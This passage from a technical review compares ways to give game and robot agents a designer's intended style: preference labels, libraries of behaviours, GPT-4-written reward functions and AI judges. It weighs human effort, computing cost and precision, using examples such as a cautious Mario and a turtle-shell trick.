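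The researchers also used the interface to teach behaviours that had no reward function. Walker learned to do the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes, and Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. These demonstrations are closer to what a game designer would need, although the people giving the preferences had also designed the tool.

To teach caution, a designer could compare a group of clips in which Mario waits for enemies with a group in which he runs at them. This works only if the clustering separates these behaviours. A Mario who hesitates sensibly and one who dithers may move in almost the same way, so software that compares positions and movements could group them together. The designer would then have to sort the clips by hand. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round.

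### Picking a behaviour and letting a language model rewrite the reward

A reward model starts with no knowledge of the task, so it needs early labels to learn obvious things, such as that a walking robot shouldn't lie on the ground. A language model can write a plausible reward function from a description of the task before anyone has made a choice, so the person's choices are only needed to correct that function.

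Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, short for In-Context Preference Learning, built a system that works in five rounds:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives a description of the task and basic code from the simulator, and writes six reward functions as short programs.
2. The software trains a separate agent on each function and records a video of the result.
3. A person picks the best and the worst of the six videos.
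4. GPT-4 receives the two corresponding functions, along with data on how each part of them behaved during training and how the winning functions changed from round to round. It then writes six new ones.

After the last round, the person picks the best of the five winners. The language model never changes, because the picks only affect the text it receives.

One trial, in which a humanoid robot had to run as fast as possible, shows the effect on the code. The first winning function weighted speed at 0.5, staying near a target speed at 0.25 and smooth movement at 0.25. GPT-4 raised the weight on speed to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. In the fifth round, it lowered that weight to 0.7 and added a term for staying upright. The winning agent's score rose from 5.8 to 8.2 over the five rounds.

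#### How much the picks added

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three label methods, PEBBLE, SURF and PrefPPO, on nine simulated tasks. PrefPPO is an on-policy method like the one from 2017. A program made all the choices, using a hidden score. The researchers counted each ICPL choice among six videos as several comparisons, for a total of 49, and gave the label methods either 49 or 15,000 comparisons. They also tested a version of ICPL without feedback, in which GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions.

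All the methods reached the same score on the two easiest tasks. These are the scores on the other seven, where higher is better:

| Method and comparisons | Quadcopter | Robot dog | Ant | Humanoid | Franka arm | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO, 49 | −1.07 | −1.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| PEBBLE, 49 | −1.19 | −1.34 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
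| SURF, 49 | −1.20 | −1.35 | 0.87 | 2.41 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| PrefPPO, 15,000 | −0.25 | −1.36 | 4.63 | 1.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| PEBBLE, 15,000 | −0.23 | −0.73 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| SURF, 15,000 | −0.27 | −0.76 | 7.86 | 3.53 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ICPL without feedback | −0.04 | −0.02 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 1.00 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| ICPL, 49 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 1.00 | 13.23 | 25.03 |

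ICPL beat every label method on all seven tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. Yu and colleagues conclude that it reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30. But ICPL without feedback also beat every label method on every task. On the Allegro Hand task, in which a robot hand turns an object, ICPL had 95% of its lead over the best label method before anyone made a choice. On the humanoid task, it had 70%. Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, was the only task where most of the lead came from feedback.

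Most of the advantage therefore comes from what GPT-4 received at the start. An instruction to run as fast as possible is almost a statement of the reward, whereas the label methods inferred the goal from comparisons. If a designer can't describe the style they want, GPT-4's first attempts may be much less useful.

The version without feedback still relies on selection, since its score is that of the best agent it produced. Someone would have to watch the agents to find the best one, just as a MarioMix user looks through a library. In these tests, picking from candidates written by a language model already worked better than using thousands of labels. Feedback improved the score by 40% on the Shadow Hand task and 29% on Ant, but by only 5% on Allegro Hand. Repeated runs varied a lot, and each score is the best of five, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

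It is also unclear whether picking the worst video helps. Yu and colleagues tested two cut-down versions of ICPL that differed only in whether GPT-4 saw the losing functions. Leaving them out improved the score on four of the seven harder tasks and lowered it on the other three.

#### When people did the picking

Five volunteers with no experience of the tasks then replaced the program on five of them. In the best of five runs per task, their choices led to scores of 11.14 on Ant and 10.74 on Shadow Hand. Both scores were between those without feedback and those with the program's perfect choices. On Humanoid and Allegro Hand, the volunteers barely improved on the version without feedback. The researchers left out the robot dog because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was following its commands.

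Even these modest gains may not be due to the volunteers, because their trials used GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback came from the older GPT-4. The volunteers also made mistakes. In the first round of one trial, a volunteer picked an agent that scored 4.5 over one that scored 5.9, because the robots were running in slightly different directions and their speeds were hard to compare. The volunteer's later picks still led to a score of almost 7.

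Two more volunteers worked on making the humanoid jump like a real human, a task with no score. GPT-4's reward functions usually produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, one volunteer instead picked a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it took off. Selecting for height would have eliminated the failed jump, which was a stepping stone of the kind Woolley and Stanley describe.

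Yu and colleagues then showed 20 other people this jump and the best one that a volunteer could find among agents trained without feedback. Seventeen preferred the jump from ICPL. This is better evidence for feedback than the scores above, because a person chose both jumps. It suggests that repeated selection can lead to a behaviour that someone choosing once from a large set wouldn't find. But all 20 people compared the same two videos, so the result doesn't show how often ICPL would win if someone repeated the whole process. The researchers also didn't try to teach the jump with a label method.

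ICPL trains new agents in every round, so the volunteers had to wait several hours between picks.

#### Breeding reward functions

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) brings this idea closer to interactive evolution. It keeps a population of reward functions and uses GPT-4 in place of random mutation and crossover. GPT-4 mutates a function by changing one part of its code, such as the reward for smooth driving, and crosses two functions by combining the best parts of each.

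People decide which functions survive by comparing pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, each from an agent trained on a different function. The software converts the results into an Elo rating for each function, and functions with high ratings are more likely to become parents. People also tick boxes for what they liked or disliked, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it writes the next generation.

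ICPL builds each round on a single winner. Hazra and colleagues consider this risky, because a function that looks weak now may contain something that proves useful later. REvolve therefore divides its functions into several sub-populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. A new function survives if its rating is at least the average of its sub-population. Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, and report that its agents outperformed those from other leading methods.

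Breeding reward functions avoids the main limit on breeding policies by hand, which is that a few selections can't set millions of network weights. A few selections can guide changes to a few lines of code, and reinforcement learning then trains the network. An engineer can also read the winning function, which is impossible with a neural reward model. However, an Elo rating applies only to the function that was rated. Every new function needs its own training run and judgements, while a reward model could score the new agent's clips immediately.

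#### Choosing settings instead of writing code

If a policy already accepts a style as input, the software can avoid retraining it. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, trained a single policy for a small four-legged robot. The policy takes five numbers as input: speed, body tilt and one number for each of three gaits. A user who wants the robot to walk happily probably doesn't know which numbers to choose.

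Given some examples of settings with descriptions, GPT-4 first proposes four settings for "happy", such as trotting or bounding at different speeds. The user watches all four and ranks them, which gives six pairwise preferences. The software then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the five numbers that best explain the ranking, and the robot walks with those numbers straight away. The result can lie between the candidates, so the user isn't limited to those four.

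Six preferences are very few, so the software also cuts the clips into overlapping pieces and assumes that every piece of a preferred clip is better than every piece of the other clip. If each clip is cut into 80 pieces, one ranking becomes 6 × 80² = 38,400 comparisons. Like SURF's cropping, this adds no new information about what the user wants, and the assumption fails if the user liked only one moment in a clip.

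In simulation, an expert chose target settings for five emotions, and a program ranked the candidates against those targets. The average squared error was 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the candidates were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the settings without ranking. Both a good starting point and a ranking therefore helped.

People also favoured the combined method in two small studies. In one, eleven people watched videos of the five emotions and preferred it 76% of the time. In the other, five people each described two behaviours of their own, such as "nervous" or "playful", and ranked four candidates for each. They gave the combined method an average of 5.5 out of 7 for how well it matched what they had in mind. Ranking random candidates scored 4.0, and GPT-4's own choice scored 3.9. Letting people give GPT-4 further instructions raised its score only to 4.2, which supports the idea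 that it is easier to choose a style than to describe it.

This is close to a tool that samples settings of the *Horizon Forbidden West* agent and shows the designer clips from each. But the robot has five settings, and the *Horizon* agent has eighteen. Clark and colleagues expect both GPT-4's guessing and the learning from preferences to become harder as the number of settings grows. The method also can't produce a quality that none of the settings affects, or a behaviour with several stages, such as creeping up to an enemy and then running away.

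#### Stronger language models

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones can adjust rewards well without any picks. In the racing task where a human expert's tuning collapsed in the last round, Afonso and colleagues let OpenAI's o3 choose the reward weights. With o3's first weights, the agent completed 12.4% of laps. After o3 received statistics on speed, crashes and timeouts, its second attempt raised this to 73.6%, and its fifth revision reached 80.4%.

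This worked because the goal was to drive fast without leaving the track, which statistics can measure. Statistics can't show whether a Mario agent looks cautious. A stronger model should write better first candidates, leaving the person less to correct. But when a description fits both sensible hesitation and dithering, the designer still has to choose between them, because even a very capable model can't infer from the description which one is intended.

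### Using labels to shape the candidate set

MAP-Elites can only spread its candidates along axes that someone chose for its map. Labels offer a way to learn those axes from people, who can often see that two behaviours differ without being able to say how.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, ask a different question from the usual one. A person sees three behaviours and decides whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. The software learns to place behaviours on a map so that the distances match these answers. If the person chooses the second behaviour, the loss is:

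loss = max(0, m + d₁₂ − d₁₃)

Here d₁₂ and d₁₃ are the distances on the map from the first behaviour to the second and third, and m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 0.5, d₁₂ is 0.4 and d₁₃ is 0.7. The loss is 0.2, so training moves the second behaviour closer to the first or the third further from it. If d₁₂ stays at 0.4, the loss falls to zero once d₁₃ reaches 0.9, and the answer has no further effect.

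MAP-Elites then searches for good solutions in every part of this map. The person's first answers are about random behaviours, which are often poor, so they answer new questions as the search finds better behaviours, and the software adjusts the map. Because an answer about similarity doesn't depend on which behaviour the person likes, designers who want different Marios could share the same map, as long as they notice the same differences.

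Ding and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with many reachable positions and a robot in a maze. A program answered the questions by comparing the true positions of the arm or robot. The results below combine the quality of the solutions with how much of the true space they cover:

| Source of the axes | Arm, all solutions found | Arm, solutions kept | Maze, all solutions found | Maze, solutions kept |
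|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without feedback | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Similarity judgements | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Over the whole search, the learned axes did almost as well as the true ones. But a designer would normally pick from the final collection of solutions that the search keeps. In the maze, that collection was no better than one made without feedback and scored about half as much as one based on true positions. The software could save every solution it finds, but the designer would then have far more to look through.

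The evidence from people concerns pictures. Ding and colleagues used the method to make an image generator's results more varied. They used a model trained on human similarity judgements to answer the method's questions. Fifty people then compared the results with the generator's best ordinary images. On average, 58% preferred the more varied set and 32% preferred the ordinary one.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, get more information from each set of three behaviours by asking which two are most similar and which two are most different. They applied this to robot gaits that should differ in how much they use each foot, so that a damaged robot can switch to another gait. Their model predicted both answers correctly 56% to 72% of the time on three of the four robots and 31% of the time on the fourth, a humanoid, compared with about 17% for guessing. A model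 using the loss function of Ding and colleagues was less accurate on all four robots, though only slightly so on the humanoid.

Better predictions only partly carried over to the candidate set. A search that used the true measure of foot use scored on average about two and a half times as high as one that used the learned measure, a gap that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained on 25,000 answers from a program. A person working at the pace of the contractors in 2017 would need at least 21 to 35 hours to give that many. Neither team asked people to judge how similar agents' behaviours were, so it is unknown whether the method would find the differences that matter to a designer.

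#### Asking for more or less of something

Designers can often name part of what they want. A designer who can't define caution may still know that this Mario should keep further from enemies. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a method for such cases. The person looks at one behaviour at a time and asks for more or less of a named quality, such as the softness of a robot's steps.

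Engineers first rank clips by each quality, for example from the hardest steps to the softest. The software learns from these rankings to score the softness of any clip. Without further human labels, it then uses the scores to train a second model, which rewards an agent for coming close to any requested combination of qualities. About 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two qualities.

Each correction from the user narrows the search. Suppose softness runs from 0 to 16 and the software first shows a walk at 8. If the user asks for a softer one, the next is at 12. If that is too soft, the next is at 10. After three corrections, the range has shrunk from 16 to 2. A preference label also gives one bit of information, but a correction says which quality to change, so the software doesn't have to work that out from many clips.

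Guan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with nine qualities in total, choosing 20 target behaviours at random for each task. It reached 80% to 100% of the targets, depending on the task, usually after three to six corrections. Learning from preference labels reached every target on two tasks, but only 5% on a task with a simulated snake. When it succeeded, it took 85 to 162 labels on average. Both methods chose from behaviours that the researchers had already created, so the difference wasn't due to slow training.

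The comparison leaves out the work engineers did beforehand to label the 200 clips. That work is more worthwhile if many people use the same qualities than if one designer needs them for a single character. The targets were also combinations of the nine qualities the software had learned, and the researchers measured success with their own formulas. A real designer may want something that none of the qualities describes.

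Guan and colleagues also tried a version that learns to make one small change at a time, which could in principle handle any number of qualities. It was less reliable and sometimes returned the behaviour unchanged. Both versions worked less well near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement, so a designer might get a moderately cautious Mario more easily than an extremely timid one.

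If the list doesn't include the quality the designer needs, the designer can teach it to the software by ranking clips. To teach hesitation, they would order clips of Mario from least to most hesitant. This takes more work than picking one Mario, but later users could ask for more or less hesitation without labelling any clips.

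## Which method costs less

Researchers who work on preference labels usually measure cost in queries, the questions a person has to answer. A studio that wants a cautious Mario has other costs. The designer spends time watching and choosing, and may have to wait for new behaviour before choosing again. Computers have to run the game and train the agent. Engineers may have to write reward functions before the designer can start. Methods often cut one of these costs by raising another, so the table below compares all four.

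| Method | Person's attention | Wait between choices | Computing | Expert work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels (Christiano and colleagues) | 30 minutes to 5 hours per behaviour | Seconds, but labelling continues during training | One training run per behaviour | Setting up the training, but no reward function |
| Interactive evolution (Woolley and Stanley) | About 30 choices in 5 to 7 minutes | Seconds on average | About 7,000 tests of small networks | Choosing the network's inputs and a measure of novelty |
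| Behaviour library (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi) | 13 to 20 minutes per level | None | Training 11 playstyles, once | 11 reward functions |
| One policy with many styles (Capobianco and colleagues) | Not measured | Under a second to switch weapons | Three days on one H100 with 100 workers, once | A task reward and 18 style rewards |
| Ranked settings (Clark and colleagues) | Watching and ranking four clips | None | Training one policy, once | Choosing five settings and writing examples |
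| ICPL (Yu and colleagues) | Watching 30 videos | Several hours | 30 training runs per behaviour | A task description and simulator code |

Preference labels need little preparation but a new training run for each behaviour, while interactive selection needs a lot of preparation to build a library but almost nothing afterwards.

The figures also come from very different tasks. It is easier to see whether a robot has left a maze than whether Mario looks cautious, so the table shows where each method takes time and effort but can't be used to rank them. Ranking them would require the same people to use both labelling and selection on one game, and no published study appears to have done this.

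The closest available comparison is a user study by Kompatscher and colleagues, in which ten people gave feedback both by comparing pairs of clips and by comparing groups of clips. Each session took about two hours, although people gave feedback for only 42 minutes of it. Comparing groups produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but if the two interfaces were equally good, it would do so in seven or more sessions 17% of the time by chance. Both interfaces train a reward model, so the study compares two ways of labelling rather than labelling with interactive selection.

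### What a query count leaves out

ICPL appears to need far less human effort than the label methods because Yu and colleagues count its effort as 49 queries. They calculate this as if the person compared the videos two at a time. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. That makes 45 comparisons over five rounds, and choosing among the five winners takes four more.

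This is a reasonable guide to the person's effort, but GPT-4 receives only the picks, which contain less information than 49 answers. Information is measured in *bits*, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. With six videos, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to name a best and a worst, so each round carries at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Five rounds carry at most 24.5 bits and the final pick another 2.3, for a total of about 27.

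A label that says which of two clips is better carries at most one bit, so 700 labels carry at most 700 bits. OpenAI likewise describes its backflip labels as about 900 bits of feedback. The true amount is lower, because people make mistakes and some answers are predictable. If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, 5% of their answers are wrong. Each label then carries at most 0.71 bits, so 700 labels carry at most about 500 bits. An answer that the reward model can already predict with 90% confidence carries less than half a bit.

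Even so, the person in ICPL provides far less information than the labellers did. GPT-4 supplies the rest, which is why ICPL, even without feedback, could beat methods with 15,000 labels. A method may therefore need few queries because a language model or an expert has supplied most of the information, rather than because it makes better use of the person's choices.

The same is true of MarioMix. Choosing one of 11 playstyles for each of five segments conveys 5 × log₂ 11, or about 17 bits. That is enough because experts have already written the 11 reward functions, and the designer only has to choose which one applies to each segment.

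Software can also inflate a count of human feedback. Clark and colleagues' method can draw 38,400 comparisons from one ranking of four clips, but together they carry only log₂ 24, or 4.6, bits of information. If researchers reported all 38,400 as human feedback, the method would appear to need more feedback than any other described here.

Rankings can get more information from each question, up to 6.9 bits for a ranking of five clips. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests this with an AI judge that ranks three, four or five outcomes at a time. The researchers fit the reward model with the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the outcomes, then the best of those left, and so on. In every environment, at least one of the three sizes did best or came close. But the researchers had to try all three to find out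 which worked, so a longer ranking isn't reliably better.

Bits don't measure effort either. A contractor needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. Choosing the best and worst of six videos must take longer, but Yu and colleagues don't report how long their volunteers took.

### Thousands of labels, not millions

Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and none of their experiments took more than five hours of human time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi justify MarioMix's library partly by saying that most interactive methods need "up to millions of human feedback samples". At three seconds each, a million labels would take more than 800 hours.

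The claim seems to come from confusing the person's feedback with the agent's experience. Its sources include Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's own survey, which mentions millions of "interaction cycles" and cites Christiano and colleagues' study and a paper on agents that learned Atari games from the score. Those agents did need millions of steps. When Christiano and colleagues taught a car in *Enduro* to keep level with the traffic, for example, the agent saw four million frames while the person answered about 1,300 queries. The survey also mentions a method that achieved good results in a video game with 15 minutes of human feedback.

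Some tasks need more labels. Yu and colleagues say a robot needs over 10,000 comparisons to learn to press a button well. At the contractors' pace, that would take 8 to 14 hours, which is a lot for one designer but about a hundredth of what MarioMix's premise implies. The better argument for a library is that it saves the designer waiting time and the studio extra training runs.

### Computing has overtaken labour

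In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training one Atari agent. A virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

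Labelling has since become cheaper on some tasks. PEBBLE's backflip needed only 50 labels, which would take about four minutes at the contractors' pace. That would be cheap even at a designer's rate, which is higher than the minimum wage.

Researchers have moved on to games that need far more computing. Ma and colleagues report that a full training run for a *Gran Turismo 7* agent takes about ten days on an A100 graphics processor, with a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles running the game. They search for a good reward function in four rounds, training five agents in each round for a fifth of the full length. If training time is proportional to length, the search takes 40 days of A100 time and the final agent another ten.

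Assuming the A100 costs $1 an hour, these 50 days would cost $1,200, not counting the consoles. An AI judge compares every pair of agents in each round, for 40 comparisons in all. A person who spent five minutes on each pair would need 3 hours and 20 minutes, and would have to earn $360 an hour to cost as much as the computing.

In a game like this, it matters more to avoid training runs than to avoid labels. Ma and colleagues try to do so by having a language model write ten reward functions per round and training only the five that agree best with earlier comparisons. They score each function with a formula:

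σ = (2P − n) / n

Here n is the number of past comparisons, and P is the number in which the reward function gives the higher reward to the clip the judge preferred. A function that matches the judge in 30 of 40 comparisons scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5, and one that ranks clips at random scores about 0.

In the researchers' tests, these scores predicted the judge's later choices clearly better than chance only with about 100 comparisons or more. Each search collected at most 40, so the screening probably did little to improve the choice of which functions to train. A studio could solve this by first collecting a hundred more comparisons, using existing agents, which would cost little compared with even one wasted training run.

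The balance is different for small simulated bodies. Yu and colleagues completed an entire ICPL experiment, with its 30 training runs, in less than a day on one A100 machine. Their main problem was how long the volunteers had to wait.

### Waiting for the next choice

An ICPL volunteer waits several hours for each new set of six videos. At that pace, a designer could take most of a week to complete five rounds. The task may require little attention in total, but the designer has to remember each time what they were looking for. In MarioMix, the next clip is ready immediately, so a designer can try a playstyle, reject it and try another within a minute.

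The wait matters most when designers work out what they want by watching the agent. A designer who realises that a timid Mario is less useful than a slow one loses a few seconds in MarioMix and half a day in ICPL. Yu and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by training one agent continuously while the reward function changes, as the label methods already do.

People who give preference labels rarely have to wait for another pair of clips, since the software can always draw more from the current policy. But they have to keep coming back, because the reward model needs new labels as the agent learns.

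Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the number of labelling sessions by asking questions in batches. They prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, so once training is long, each doubling of its length adds about the same number of sessions. Their experiments used synthetic labels and a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, so it is still unclear whether people find a few long sessions easier than many short ones.

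### When a library repays its preparation

Whether a library is worth building depends on how many bots or levels the studio needs. Let F be the hours that experts spend preparing the library, L the hours a designer needs to get one bot by labelling, and P the hours needed to pick one from the library. The library has repaid its preparation after this many bots:

n = F / (L − P)

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi don't report how long their 11 reward functions took to write. OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward took two hours, and at that rate F would be 22 hours. Labelling the same backflip took just under an hour, so L is about one hour. MarioMix's two developers spent 13 to 20 minutes on each level. If each level needs one new labelled bot, the library saves time overall after 29 to 33 levels. If each level needs five different behaviours, labelling takes five hours per level and the library saves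 time after five levels.

The answer depends heavily on these guesses. If an expert's hour costs twice as much as a designer's, the number of levels doubles. If 50 labels are enough for each bot, labelling takes less time than picking, and the library never saves human hours overall. It could still be worth building to reduce waiting and computing.

A studio could also fill the library with bots trained on labels. By OpenAI's figures, training 11 bots this way would take 11 hours of labelling instead of 22 hours of reward writing, and the studio would recover that time in half as many levels. The designer would not be limited to styles an engineer can write down.

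Computing costs are simpler to compare. If every policy takes the same amount of computing to train, a library of 11 uses less than labelling once the studio needs a twelfth bot. A single policy with adjustable styles could use less from the second bot, if it takes no longer to train than an ordinary policy. In a game where each training run takes ten days, this saving could easily exceed the cost of writing the rewards.

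All of this applies only within one game, because another game would need its own policies and more expert work. A studio that wants a single unusual character is therefore likely to spend less by using preference labels, while one that has to test dozens of levels is more likely to benefit from a library of policies.

### Letting an AI judge do the choosing

Studios could also save human time by having an AI model judge the clips. The judge is usually a *vision-language model*, which can interpret pictures as well as text.

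On simple questions, even a small model can come close to human judgement. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people rated 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale of player progress. Two people's ratings were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was within one level of a person's rating 90.4% of the time, compared with 77.3% and 81.2% for two other models. This standard is lenient, because two judges choosing levels at random would meet it 52% of the time. The ratings also don't measure style of play.

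#### Judges do worse from video alone

Ma and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could compare racing agents on speed, rule-following and sportsmanship. Ten people who knew *Gran Turismo 7* watched pairs of races and chose the better driver, and pairs of people agreed with each other 78.54% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.14% of the time when given both the video and data on the car's movements, 71.48% with the data alone, and 62.96% with the video alone.

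*BrowserArena* (2025) reports a similar weakness for agents that carry out tasks on websites. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 68% of 25 tasks when given a written record of the agent's actions and an animation of the screen. Agreement rose to 79% without the animation and fell to 48% without the written record, even though the model reported more confidence without the record. Guessing would give about 33%, because the judge could also declare a tie.

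This weakness reduces the saving for a game designer, who judges by watching. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to favour either clip, each answer from a judge that agrees with people 74% of the time gives about 0.17 bits of information on what a person would choose. At 63% agreement, this falls to 0.05 bits, so the judge must answer about three and a half times as many questions to give the same information. Extra answers cost little, but they help only if the judge's mistakes are random.

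Preference labels from small vision language models are often inconsistent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested such models on pictures of robot tasks and showed them every pair in both orders. Most did better than chance, but on four robot-arm tasks, at least 80% of their choices favoured the second picture. A consistent judge would choose the second picture exactly half the time, so these models must have contradicted themselves on roughly 60% of pairs or more when the order changed. Asking in both orders exposes the problem but doubles the number of questions.

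In the same study, potential-based reward shaping kept poor labels from making the agent worse than one trained only on the original task reward, but it also limits how much labels can change the agent's style.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested a range of models on 100 pairs of pictures per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly more than 70% of the time on every task, and a smaller model reached 90% on milking a cow and shearing a sheep in *Minecraft*. The correct answers came from automatic labels rather than people, and the tasks had clear goals that a single picture could show.

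Judging a clip takes more computing than judging a picture. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that gives its judge only the first, middle and last frames of each clip, because using 30 frames made each query much slower. Three frames may be enough to show whether a robot has opened a drawer. But if Mario pauses for half a second before a jump, the whole pause could fall between two frames, and the judge would miss the behaviour that makes him look cautious.

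Most of these judges are small or old models, so current frontier models would probably do better. None of the studies tested whether a judge could recognise a style that the designer hadn't described.

#### A few human comments still help

Ma and colleagues' system also asks a person to comment on the best agent in each round. To find out how much these comments contribute, they ran three versions of the whole search ten times each. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five agents trained with Sony's own reward function.

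| Version | Agents trained per round | Valid final agents | Better than Sony's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge and human comments | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Human comments, no AI judge | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| AI judge and AI comments | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Using AI comments instead of human ones saved one person a few minutes per search, but seven of the ten searches failed to produce a valid agent. With human comments and no AI judge, the system trained only a fifth as many agents during the search and still produced eight valid ones. One of the researchers, who knew both the game and the system, wrote all the human comments, so a designer's comments might help less. But when each search takes weeks of computing, even a moderate improvement would justify the time spent writing them.

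## Which method comes closer to the designer's intent

A method is *precise* if the final agent behaves much as the designer wanted. Interactive selection can fall short because the candidate set doesn't contain the right behaviour, or because the designer never finds it. With preference labels, the reward model may learn something other than what the designer meant, or training may fail to produce the behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

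### How studies measure the gap

The most direct measure is to ask the designer, since nobody else knows what they had in mind. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi did this when they surveyed MarioMix's two developers. But people may rate a bot generously when they have just spent an hour on it, and an answer such as "some resemblance" doesn't show what is missing.

Other researchers ask people to vote, as Yu and colleagues did with the humanoid jump. Voters who didn't make the agent have less reason to be generous. But they can only judge it against an idea they share, such as how a human jumps, so they can't tell whether Mario matches one designer's idea of caution.

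Most research on labels checks its results against a hidden true reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) measures how closely the learned rewards correlate with the environment's own, and how well an agent trained on them scores. These measures are reasonable because the labellers' instructions closely matched the environment's reward, which for Hopper favoured speed and stability. The same check is impossible for a style that nobody has written down. Nabail and colleagues point out that labels can't identify a single true reward, because many reward functions imply the same choices. The agent's behaviour is therefore a better test of precision than the reward values.

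A program can also measure behaviour directly, as Capobianco and colleagues' style score does, but only if the style can be defined by things the program can count. Without a study that applies any of these measures to both labelling and selection, the two methods can be compared only by how each one fails.

### The turtle shell trick

One MarioMix developer wanted Mario to stomp on a turtle and then kick its shell into the remaining enemies. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a turtle withdraws into its shell when Mario lands on it. If Mario then runs into the shell, it slides away and knocks out whatever it hits. MarioMix allows 161,051 mixtures of 11 playstyles over five segments, but the developer couldn't get the behaviour they wanted from any of them.

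The number of mixtures is a poor measure of precision, because a mixture only determines which of the 11 policies controls each segment. A segment lasts about five seconds, while the stomp and the kick can happen within a second or two of each other. Unless one policy already performs the whole trick, a mixture can produce it only if a segment boundary falls between the two moves.

Even if the library contained a suitable policy, the search might not find it, because MarioMix's profiles record frequencies and not order. Suppose the profile has only three actions and two situations, and Mario has a mushroom that lets him survive one hit. These two playthroughs then have the same profile:

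| Step | Situation | Playthrough with the trick | Playthrough without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enemy close | Jumps right and lands on the turtle | Runs right into the turtle and gets hurt |
| 2 | Enemy close | Runs right and kicks the shell into the other enemies | Jumps right to get away |
| 3 | Enemy far away | Walks right | Walks right |

Each playthrough has one jump, one run and one walk, with two steps close to an enemy and one far away. All the frequencies match, so the distance between the two profiles is zero. Linking each action to its situation wouldn't help, because both playthroughs contain the same pairs. The software would have to record order, for example by counting how often one action follows another. With MarioMix's ten actions, that would add 100 numbers to the profile.

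Exact ties are less likely in the real tool, which records situations in more detail, but a short event still hardly changes the profile of a long demonstration. In a demonstration of 100 actions, replacing one walk with one run changes two frequencies by 0.01 each. With three actions in the profile, the resulting distance is (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0) / 3, or about 0.00007. This is a hundredth of the distance between the designer and the slow bot in the earlier example. The search therefore matches Mario's general habits, and the trick has almost no effect on the result. Action counts also capture little of what an agent values or which trade-offs it accepts, which Lin argues are part of a decision-making style along with the pattern of choices.

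The bot's inputs, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe them, don't include whether a turtle is inside its shell, so the bot may also be unable to tell when to stomp and when to kick. If so, an engineer would have to change the inputs and train new policies, which is the work that MarioMix is supposed to spare the designer.

### What labels can add

Labels can produce behaviour that no candidate shows at the start, as they did with Hopper's backflip. To teach the turtle shell trick, a designer could first prefer clips in which Mario lands on a turtle, then clips in which he also touches the shell, and finally clips in which the shell hits another enemy. Training makes each partial success more common, so the next one is more likely to appear.

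The first partial success still has to happen by chance, so labelling also has a candidate set. This set consists of whatever the current policy does, although it changes as the policy learns.

A reward model can also fail for the same reason as MarioMix's search. Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by summing the rewards for its steps. The two playthroughs in the table contain the same steps, so a reward model with these inputs would give them equal scores however many labels it received. If the inputs showed whether the turtle was in its shell, the model could treat running into a shell and running into a turtle as different steps, rewarding one and penalising the other.

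### Which preferences a reward can express

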